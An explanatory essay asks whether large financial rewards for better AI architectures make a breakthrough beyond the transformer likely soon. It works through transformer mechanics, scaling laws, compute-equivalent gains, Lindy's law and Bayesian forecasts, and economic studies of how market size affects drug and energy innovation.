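# Whether large rewards for better AI architectures justify expecting breakthroughs

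## What an AI architecture is and how its improvement is measured

The architecture of an AI system is the fixed layout of computations in its neural network: which numbers the network multiplies and adds, in what order, and where the results go. Engineers choose this layout before training. Training then sets the weights, or parameters, which are the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

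A better architecture would be worth vast sums to whoever found it, and some forecasters take that as a reason to expect a breakthrough soon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has bet that another architecture remains to be found that would bring as large a gain as the transformer did over the LSTM, the design that led language modeling before it. Marcus reports the bet in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and points out that Altman did not claim to have found such an architecture. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay with a median date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence, argues instead that researchers have captured a great deal of intelligence with little effort, so a little more effort should capture a great deal more. Others note that, despite these rewards, the leading models are still transformers nine years after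 the design was introduced in 2017, so perhaps the easy improvements have already been found. Judging between these views requires knowing what an architecture contributes to a model and how to measure an improvement.

### A token's path through a transformer

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The river burst its". It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training (512 numbers in the base model of 2017). It then adds a second list that encodes the token's position, because the attention step that follows would otherwise ignore word order.

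Attention lets information move between tokens. For every token, the network computes three more lists, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current numbers by three learned matrices. It then computes the dot product of the query for "its" with the key of every token up to and including "its". Each dot product is a single number, which is high when the two lists point the same way. The network divides these numbers by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which keeps them in a range where training works well. A function called softmax then turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for "its" is the average of the tokens' values, using these weights. If "river" gets a weight of 0.7, most of what "its" receives comes from "river". Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. A mask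 sets the weight of every later token to zero so that the model cannot copy the token it is being trained to predict.

A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Both the attention step and the feed-forward step have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so each step only has to adjust the token's numbers rather than rebuild them. Attention, the feed-forward layer and the residual connections (with a rescaling after each step) make up one block. The 2017 design stacks six blocks, and after the last one a final matrix gives a score to each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and if training has gone well, "banks" gets a high one.

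The translation model had two such stacks, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. Language models usually keep only the decoder. Developers have since changed the attention step, the position codes and the feed-forward layer. Even so, the research organization Epoch AI writes in its newsletter that GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, do not look that different as algorithms. A single pass through the network still takes the same amount of time however hard the question is. Partly because of this, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* calls transformers "fundamentally limited", which is one reason to think something better exists.

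An LSTM (long short-term memory network) handles the same text quite differently. It keeps a hidden state, a running summary in the form of a list of numbers, and updates it one token at a time. The state at token 1,000 depends on the state at token 999, which depends on the state at 998, and so on back to the start. During training this is a serious handicap. The whole text is already known, so a transformer can compute its predictions for all 1,000 positions at once, and the chips used for training are good at exactly that kind of parallel work. The LSTM has to take its 1,000 steps in order. (When they generate new text, both designs produce one token after another.)

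In an LSTM reading 1,000 tokens, information from the first token also has to survive 999 updates before it can affect the last one, while a transformer connects the two in one attention step. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both designs on the same text and found that LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. However, attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that a self-attention layer takes fewer operations than a recurrent one only when the text has fewer tokens than there are numbers representing each token, 512 in their base model. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a running summary, but unlike LSTMs they can process tokens either one at a time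 or through an equivalent parallel computation, as *A Transformer Alternative Emerges* explains.

### What is not architecture

A model's performance depends on more than its architecture, and an improvement in any of the other factors can look from outside like a better architecture. One factor is the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. Vaswani and colleagues used an existing optimizer called Adam, which also works for LSTMs. The developer also chooses the training data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Changing the number and width of a transformer's layers doesn't change its architecture, and can have little effect on its performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

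Training begins with a general stage, pretraining, in which the model predicts tokens across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate that the fine-tuning they surveyed typically cost under 1% of the original training cost. Their term "post-training enhancements" also includes prompting methods and programs wrapped around the model, some of which change no weights.

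Studies differ in what they count as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines an "algorithm" to include the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the split of compute between model size and data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out post-training, and its method cannot separate the effects of better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for the whole fall in the compute that a given capability requires, whether from better algorithms or better data. It is useful to keep that term for the whole and use "algorithmic progress" for the part that comes from architecture, optimizers and training methods. Because both include more than architecture, a published rate of either does not measure architectural progress alone.

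### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Researchers usually compare pretraining methods by their validation loss, which is the model's average error on text held back from training. At each position in that text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and compute its negative natural logarithm. The result is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 3.0 for a probability of one twentieth. The loss is the average of these values over the held-back text, and lower is better. It can never reach zero, because no person or model could predict every word of a text.

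They also need the cost. Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from the arithmetic of the network. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, and for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens

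C ≈ 6ND.

The rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text, which is small for big models processing moderately long passages. The rule can be checked against Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the budget they were aiming for, which was that of an earlier model, Gopher, and which they estimated at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

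A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as these quantities grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model of the text would have. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit and found that the original optimization had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula for C4, a body of web text, and its constants work out to E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. With these, the formula gives the following for Gopher, Chinchilla, and a hypothetical run that reaches Gopher's loss with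 the least compute. The losses are only illustrative, because neither Gopher nor Chinchilla was trained on C4 alone.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 2.05 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |
| Cheapest run at Gopher's loss | 46 billion | 900 billion | 2.5 × 10^23 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 2.05 |

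Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Its developers could have reached the same loss with about half the compute, without a new architecture, by training a smaller transformer on more text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any extra compute into size, but Hoffmann and colleagues advised growing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Chinchilla, which was trained this way, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

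The formula is still commonly used, but it has known weaknesses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse the further one extrapolates beyond the runs used to fit it. The formula's estimate of the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, about 20, has been more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with the budget because α and β are nearly equal in practice. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run.

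### Compute-equivalent gain

The comparison with Gopher used the standard unit for improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for a given performance. In the method Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers train a model with compute C by the old method and record its performance. They then train another with the same compute and the improvement added, and estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it. The gain is C′/C.

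Suppose the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one reaches it with a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10^23. The gain is 4. If the developer trains the new method with the full 10^24 FLOP, and the gain is still 4 at that scale, the result is as good as the old method would achieve with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though the electricity bill is still for 10^24. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain over a stated reference method, so in this example it is 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

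Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so doubling compute lowers loss by only about 3.4%. On that curve, a method that cut loss by 5% at every level of compute would have the same effect as multiplying compute by (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8.

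There the gain is the same at every budget, but it need not be. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat it as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Write the reducible loss, the part above E, as k₁C^(−γ₁) for the old method and k₂C^(−γ₂) for the new. Setting the two equal at matching performance gives

f(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/γ₂) × C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If the new method's loss falls faster with compute (γ₂ greater than γ₁), the gain grows with the compute budget. The improvement is then scale-dependent, and a single number for it means little unless the compute is also given. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the move from LSTMs to transformers seems to have been this kind of improvement.

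A steep efficiency curve is therefore not in itself evidence that researchers keep finding new designs. If nobody invented anything after the transformer and budgets kept rising, the gain measured against the LSTM would grow every year, but the gain measured against the first transformer would stay at 1. Gundlach and colleagues make the general point that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another.

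The unit has other limits. It is measured on a particular benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the training compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, helps mostly with sums. The unit also counts operations rather than time, so it does not capture the benefit of an architecture that does the same operations in parallel and finishes in a tenth of the time. Such speedups were much of the transformer's original appeal. Epoch AI also points to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can dramatically cut the compute needed for a known capability, but it does not let the developer use the saving to surpass the larger model, although the notion of effective compute implies that it would.

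### Two things called "returns"

Arguments about breakthroughs often confuse two quantities that are both called returns. One is the reward, which is the money or advantage that a better design brings its developer. A gain of 4 saves $75 million for a company that plans to spend $100 million on a training run, and ten times as much for one that plans to spend $1 billion. The reward grows with the size of the industry, whether or not better designs are getting easier to find.

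The other quantity is research returns, which describe how efficiency responds to effort. Under the usual definition, given by Epoch AI, returns are r if doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. Doubling the effort therefore doubles efficiency at r = 1 and quadruples it at r = 2. At r = 0.5, quadrupling efficiency takes sixteen times the effort. Cumulative effort includes all research since the field began, so a field with 10,000 researcher-years behind it needs another 10,000 to double the total.

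The optimists' argument starts from the reward, which is plainly large and attracts people and money. How much those people improve efficiency depends on r, which can't be inferred from the size of the reward. The sceptics in effect infer from the transformer's long dominance that r has become low, at least for architecture. Even if they are right, r for software as a whole could stay high through better data or training methods while the basic design stayed the same. A high r also wouldn't be enough to predict when a breakthrough will come, because 2^r describes the total improvement, which can come from one large discovery or a hundred small ones.

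## Do large rewards show that a breakthrough is near?

Large rewards alone do not show that a breakthrough is near, because each step of the argument from reward needs an assumption that the size of the reward does not establish. The argument is that a company that found a much better design would gain an enormous sum, so AI companies put people and money into the search. The harder they search, the more likely they are to succeed in any given year, so a breakthrough should come soon. A breakthrough here means a new architecture or training method with a gain comparable to that of the move from LSTMs to transformers.

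### From a reward to a date

Large rewards can bring a breakthrough closer only if they draw people towards new designs, and they may draw them elsewhere. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, thinks they have. In a talk covered by VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* in October 2025, he said that unprecedented money and talent had narrowed research. He said that investors press for returns, academics choose projects they can safely publish, and anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing much the same thing. The transformer itself, as he remembers it, came out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches, with no pressure from management. Jones has an interest in this view, because his company, Sakana AI, recruits researchers by offering them this kind of freedom, and he offered recollections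 rather than measurements. Even so, he is plausibly right that people have less reason to look for a new technology when the existing one works this well.

A developer can also earn a great deal by making transformers bigger and training them better, and that work competes for the same researchers. Altman is betting on a new architecture, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling a bet against the scaling of large language models "quite misguided".

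Even if the effort does go into new designs, it may not raise the chance of success by enough to matter. Four groups pursuing one idea do not have four times the chance of one group, and a chance can double and still be small. At 1% a year, the median wait for a discovery is 69 years, and at 2% it is 34. We can't tell from the value of the prize whether the annual chance is closer to 1% or 2%, or far higher than both. Cheap fusion power has been worth a fortune for seventy years, and nobody has achieved it. How strongly discovery responds to reward is an empirical question that economists have studied in other industries.

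Predicting when a breakthrough will come is harder still. A better architecture was also worth a great deal last year, yet nothing replaced the transformer. If the chance of a breakthrough is fixed at 10% a year, past failures do not make success more likely next year. In *The Lindy Effect*, a study of the mathematics of waiting times, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) describes such a process as memoryless: the time remaining does not depend on the time already spent. Anyone who expects a breakthrough next year because of a reward that already existed last year needs to show what has changed.

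Help from AI itself might raise the yearly chance of a breakthrough. In the remark that Marcus quotes, Altman suggests using AI to look for the "mega breakthrough", and last year's researchers had weaker systems to help them. Growth in research effort might also raise the chance, but that depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson worked through this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He models research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. A trial can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in either the total researcher-years so far or the compute used for the largest AI systems. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI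 will take.

Under that definition, a field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, however large it is. Its yearly chance of success rises only if growth speeds up. Davidson explains in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that the top of his range comes from forecasting such an acceleration, with research inputs growing faster than their historical average. With his central assumptions, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts researcher-years and 15% if he counts compute (the last figure also gives half its weight to a later starting date). These forecasts, made in 2021, are for AGI rather than a new architecture, but they show that estimates based on the same record of failure can differ by a factor of nearly four depending on the unit used to measure effort.

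### Are better designs easy to find?

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, published in 2022 under the name porby, relies on more than the size of the reward. porby claims that transformers are not special and that many other designs would have done as well. GPT-3 drops the transformer's encoder, BERT drops the decoder, and both work. A recurrent network without any attention apparently matched transformers of similar size, although porby concedes that nobody had yet tried one at the scale of Chinchilla. In principle, a big enough network of plain feed-forward layers with a good optimizer could learn whatever a transformer computes. porby thinks transformers won because they came early and were easy to train in parallel, and everyone then rushed to see how far they would scale. porby adds that new ideas in the field often start as hunches and that talented newcomers make real contributions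 within months, which would not happen in a mature field that had run out of easy discoveries.

Much of this evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one at issue. If several designs can reach the transformer's level, progress need not stall when one of them stops improving, as porby concludes. But a breakthrough has to beat the transformer by a wide margin, and a network that only matches it is no evidence that any design can do that. Such ties might even be evidence against a breakthrough, because when quite different designs perform equally well, perhaps the choice of design matters less than the data and compute. The observation about hunches is more relevant, because it suggests that ideas are easy to find. But even a hundred small improvements from hunches might not show how often a hunch produces a large one.

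porby's point about investment comes closest to the argument from reward. The chipmaker NVIDIA took in $151 million from data centers in the quarter that ended in July 2016, $655 million in the same quarter of 2019 and $3.8 billion in that of 2022, a 25-fold rise in six years. porby grants that such a surge proves little by itself, since companies may simply be exploiting a recent advance, and their demand could flatten once they have done so. But porby thinks that a surge is likelier in a world where AGI is near than in one where it is far away.

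This is a Bayesian argument, and its strength depends on how much more likely a surge is if AGI is near than if it isn't. If someone puts 30% on AGI being near, and a surge is twice as likely in that case, seeing one should move them to 46%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, they should move to 34%. porby gives no ratio. porby's reason for the difference is that if AGI is near, and especially if it descends from current methods, companies can make a great deal of money without any fundamental breakthrough. So if the surge is evidence of anything, it is evidence that existing methods will go a long way. Someone could accept the whole inference and still expect no new architecture. porby does expect architectures far more powerful than the transformer, but the spending on chips is not a reason to expect them.

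In the comments Darcey, a graduate student in natural language processing, replied that if slightly better architectures were easy to find, "we would have found them already". Darcey had no inside knowledge of the big companies but assumed that after 2017 a company like Google would have put some teams on scaling and others on new architectures. The impressive new language models had all come from scaling, so the architecture teams had presumably not succeeded. By this reasoning, the larger the reward, the harder people must have looked, and the stronger the evidence from their failure that better architectures are hard to find.

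The answer Darcey got was that a slightly better design won't replace one that everyone already understands. A replacement would have to be very noticeably better, particularly as it scales. A researcher who knows transformers well will usually try a new way of using them before building something from scratch. If that is right, an easy improvement could exist, and even have been published, without any large developer adopting it.

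### What years without a replacement show

A short calculation can accommodate both Darcey's argument and the answer to it. Suppose someone starts at 50% that an easy replacement for the transformer exists. If it does exist, they think, there is a 25% chance each year that developers will find it and adopt it. Six years then pass without one. If the replacement exists, the probability of those six empty years is 0.75^6, or about 0.18. If it doesn't exist, the probability is 1. By Bayes' rule the probability that it exists is now

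(0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.15.

On these numbers Darcey is right, and six years without a breakthrough are strong evidence against a replacement existing. But if the transformer is so entrenched that the yearly chance of a breakthrough is only 5% even when a replacement exists, the probability of six years without one is 0.95^6, or about 0.74. The same calculation then gives a 42% chance that a replacement exists, so the six years are very weak evidence against it.

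Neither side of the exchange mentioned that a forecast depends on both the probability that a replacement exists and the chance that developers adopt it within a given time. The table uses invented figures to show how multiplying the two gives a forecast, and it extends the example to nine years, the time from 2017 to 2026.

| Yearly chance, if a replacement exists | Years without one | Probability that one exists | Chance of adoption in the next five years |
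|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 15% | 12% |
| 25% | 9 | 7% | 5% |
| 5% | 6 | 42% | 10% |
| 5% | 9 | 39% | 9% |

Entrenchment gives a reason to keep believing that a better design exists, but not to expect one soon. Whatever kept developers from switching in the past will keep slowing them down unless it changes. After six years, the person who believes in entrenchment is almost three times as confident that the replacement exists, but slightly less confident of seeing it within five years.

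An optimist could object that 25% was always too high, because hardly anyone was looking. Jones would probably agree. Failures do little to lower an estimate that was already low. Davidson finds the same for AGI. In one of his settings, the chance starts at 1 in 300 in the field's first year, and the failures from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance only to about 1 in 365. But the objection creates a problem for the argument from reward. If the reward produced an intensive search, nine years without a replacement are evidence that easy replacements are rare. If it didn't, then large rewards do not reliably produce a search, and the argument's first premise is false. The optimist can still say that the search became serious only recently, but would need evidence of that change.

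### Alexander's estimate from elapsed time

The blogger Scott Alexander bases his argument only on how much time has passed, not on who has been searching. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he responds to people who conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about because language models can never become AGI. He accepts their premise for the sake of argument but rejects their conclusion. He argues that how long AGI will take depends on how much of the current approach it would have to replace. His landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He notes that even the sceptics want to keep some of this. By his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that the first AGI may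 come from deep learning but not from language models, and Marcus expects to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so its successor should be about nine years away. Deep learning is sixteen years old by his dating, so another advance of that size should be about sixteen years away.

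Ord traces one derivation of the rule to Richard Gott, who published it in 1993. Let T be the whole time between one breakthrough and the next, and t the part that has gone by. If the present is a random moment in that interval, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait lasts more than x further years exactly when T is greater than t + x, which is the same as t/T being less than t/(t + x). Hence

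P(wait exceeds x more years) = t/(t + x).

Setting this formula to one half gives x = t, the familiar form of the rule. Setting it to three quarters gives x = t/3, at which point there is a 25% chance that the wait is over.

| Chance that the breakthrough has arrived | Since the transformer (t = 9) | Since deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
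| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander uses the top row. He says that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer or deep learning should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who think language models are sufficient expect AGI. This is a fair reply to the complacent view, because someone who knows only the transformer's age has no grounds for ruling out an early successor. But the formula also gives a 25% chance of a wait of more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer, or 48 years for one like deep learning, and Alexander doesn't mention those figures.

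The rule gives a short wait only because the transformer is young, so it doesn't imply that a breakthrough is overdue either. If nothing has replaced the transformer by 2035, the rule will give a median wait of eighteen more years, and the implied chance of a breakthrough in the following year will be about half what it is now.

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway plays that were running when his paper appeared. By 2016 all but two had closed, each within the range he had given 95% probability. But these ranges are very wide. The equivalent range for the transformer runs from under three months to 351 years, so the rule could pass this test many times and still not help us choose between three years and thirty. Ord shows that for any set of lifespans, the rule's median estimate is too high as often as it is too low, but that this doesn't make it accurate. For example, predicting that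 everyone will live as long again as they already have is wrong by decades for most infants and pensioners. Gott also assumes complete ignorance, which no longer holds once we know anything else about the case.

Alexander's formula also makes a hidden assumption about the chance of success at the start of the wait. When time is counted in whole years, the formula closely resembles Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), or 50% before any failures. Applied to the transformer, the rule implies that someone in 2017 should have given even odds to a successor within a year. Davidson rejects the rule for AGI mainly because a 50% chance on the first trial is implausibly high, and he lets the forecaster choose a different starting chance. If a forecaster had started at 1 in 20 for the transformer's successor, then after nine years without one,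 Davidson's method would give about a 10% chance of a successor in the next three years, compared with Alexander's 25%, and a median wait of 28 more years.

#### The starting event

Alexander's figures also depend on which advance he counts from. Counting from 2024, the last entry on his list, the median wait for another advance of that size is two years and the 25th percentile is eight months. Counting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the median is 59 years and the 25th percentile is about 20. He chooses 2017 and 2010 because he takes the sceptics to think that the field went wrong at those levels, which is reasonable in an argument with them. But that doesn't settle which advance a forecast of breakthroughs should count from. If step-by-step reasoning was as big a gain as the transformer, then a new training method has already ended the wait that began in 2017, and the next wait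 began in 2024.

The choice is also harder because a breakthrough's importance may become clear only years later. In 2017 nobody could have known that the transformer would be the landmark of the decade, and ChatGPT, which is built on it, came out five years later. An equally important successor may already have been published without anyone recognizing it, in which case the formula would be measuring the wait for something that has already happened.

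#### More researchers and harder problems

Alexander considers the possibility that each breakthrough is harder to find than the last. He answers that fields also gain researchers as they grow, and that the two effects usually cancel, leaving the time between advances roughly constant. He expects AI progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to it, so he calls the law a "useful upper bound". He gives no data to show that the two effects cancel, and the gaps on his own list are far from constant: from 1967 onwards, they are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The shrinking gaps could mean that progress is accelerating, or that people remember recent steps in finer detail than old ones. The landmarks on the list also differ in size.

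If each breakthrough takes four times as much research as the one before, yearly research effort has to quadruple between breakthroughs to keep the intervals equal. Over nine years, that means growth of about 17% a year. Davidson, using the data he had in 2021, assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036, which multiplies it by 2.6 in nine years. At that rate, the intervals stay equal only if each breakthrough is 2.6 times as hard as the one before, and they lengthen if it is harder. Growth may well have been faster since 2021. But no one knows how much harder each breakthrough is than the last, and if researchers duplicate each other's work in the way Jones describes, the number of distinct attempts grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

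Alexander's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough rises in proportion to an exponentially growing workforce, that chance also grows exponentially, and Ord shows that the Lindy effect then disappears. The distribution of waiting times loses its long tail, and the transformer's age no longer helps predict the wait. Someone who expects that kind of growth should base a forecast on the growth rate instead. If difficulty rises faster than effort, Lindy's law can easily be too optimistic, in which case it doesn't give an upper bound on the wait.

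#### Whether scaling would resume where it stopped

Alexander doubts that a new architecture would take years to matter after its discovery. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the chips are now in place, so a company that believed in a new design could train it at full size almost at once. If current models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading developers try the proposals they already have. He expects scaling to then continue from the same point and at the same rate.

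The existing chips would save time. But Alexander's own list includes training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, so the five years before ChatGPT involved at least one important discovery as well as a lot of scaling. The chips would also help only a design that suits them. The LSTM, which trains step by step, could not have made full use of them, and a successor with a similar limitation would leave much of the hardware idle. Because some gains depend on scale, a developer would also have to test several candidates at considerable scale before committing to a full training run. A few months might be enough for that if a good candidate were already available, but Alexander names none. He also gives no reason why the new design should improve at the old rate. If the old design had stalled for lack of data, a different architecture might not help.

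His account of the developers' incentives also counts against his use of Lindy's law. He says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as scaling works, and Jones makes a similar complaint. If he is right, most of the search has yet to happen, so the nine years since 2017 are a poor measure of how long it takes. The timing of a breakthrough would depend largely on when scaling stops working, which we can't infer from the age of the transformer or the value of a better design.

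## Economic studies of whether larger rewards bring more discoveries

Economists who study drugs and energy have found that larger rewards bring more discoveries. They disagree widely about how many more, and some find that the extra discoveries are mostly small. The effect is hard to measure because discoveries also increase the reward. A good new drug generates sales, so a disease with many good drugs will have a large market even if market size did not lead to their discovery. Researchers therefore look for markets that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to the science.

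### Drug markets and energy prices

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the aging of the American population to test whether larger markets bring more new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that mostly young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. Holding fixed how much each age group uses each category of drug, they calculated how the category's potential market changed with the number and incomes of people of each age. They then counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each category. When the potential market was 1% larger, about 4% more new non-generic drugs appeared. For new molecular entities, which contain an active ingredient new to the American market, the increase was 4–6%.

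These effects are smaller than they look because, in another data source, a 1% larger potential market went with about 4% higher actual sales. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual sales. That is an elasticity (the percentage change in discoveries for each 1% change in reward) of about 1, or up to 1.5 for new molecular entities.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much lower elasticity of 0.23, meaning that a 10% larger market brings 2.3% more drugs. They calculate that one extra drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue. According to a 2014 version of the paper, they used sales from fourteen countries and counted new drugs launched anywhere in the world. To exclude market growth caused by the new drugs themselves, they predicted market size from national income and the number of deaths from each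 class of disease. They contrast their result with that of Acemoglu and Linn, who found that a 1% larger market brings 4% more drugs. That is a seventeenfold gap, but it shrinks to about four- to sixfold if both studies are measured against actual sales. Most other estimates for new drugs, they say, are near 0.5.

An elasticity below 1 might mean that companies develop the best ideas first and then have to pay more for each new one. But it might also mean that a larger market attracts more competitors, who push down prices and make each additional drug less profitable. In that case the elasticity would be low even if good ideas were plentiful.

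Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, counted patents instead of products. When energy is expensive, inventions that save it or supply it in other ways are worth more. He measured each energy technology's share of all successful American patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not affect the result. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, gives the long-run elasticity of energy patenting with respect to energy prices as 0.354 across 11 technologies, and says that over half of the effect arrives within five years. Inventors could react very quickly. Solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis.

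Suppose the chance of finding a breakthrough is 2% a year, and the reward then grows tenfold. If the chance rises by the same factor as the number of drugs or patents would, the four elasticities give very different forecasts of how long a breakthrough will take.

| Elasticity | Effect of a tenfold reward | New yearly chance | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.7 times as many discoveries | 3.4% | 20 years |
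| 0.354 | 2.3 times | 4.5% | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 6.3% | 11 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 20% | 3 years |

Without the larger reward, the median wait would be 34 years. The table shows that people who agree that rewards encourage discovery can still expect to wait three years or twenty, depending on the elasticity they assume. It is not a forecast, because the starting chance is invented and economists estimated these elasticities from changes much smaller than tenfold.

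Drug companies can also use patents to keep much of what a new drug earns, an advantage that the discoverer of an AI architecture may lack. Popp estimates that the median energy patent saved energy-intensive industries $14.5 million in the long run, while they spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. Inventors usually capture only part of such savings, because others can use the knowledge too. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. A company's incentive to search for a better architecture depends on how much of the value it expects to keep, which can be far less than the architecture is worth to the industry.

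### More products or larger advances

A breakthrough in AI would be more like a new way of treating a disease than like another drug of a familiar kind. New molecular entities responded to market size at least as strongly as new drugs in general, which seems encouraging, but a new molecule can work in the same way as a drug already on the market. Acemoglu and Linn also point out that the extra drugs may be less effective than the others, so counting them could overstate the benefit.

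Medicare Part D provided a more direct test. This American program subsidizes prescription drugs for elderly people, and its introduction suddenly made their illnesses more profitable to treat. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, 2014) found that companies developed more biotechnology products for those illnesses, but mostly for ones that already had several treatments. It found no increase in products for rare diseases or in products that received fast-track or priority review from the FDA. *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, 2022) measured novelty by how often earlier trials had used the same scientific approach, and found that the extra demand mainly increased trials of approaches that companies had used before.

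An earlier version of that work, *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, 2020), found little new science but some new combinations of existing approaches. That exception may matter for AI because the transformer was partly a new combination too, since researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks before 2017. So a reward that encourages people only to recombine what they know could still lead to a large advance, although these studies don't show how often it does.

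The reward seems to have had even less influence on basic research. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D began. If new kinds of drugs depend on that research, a larger market may do little to speed their discovery.

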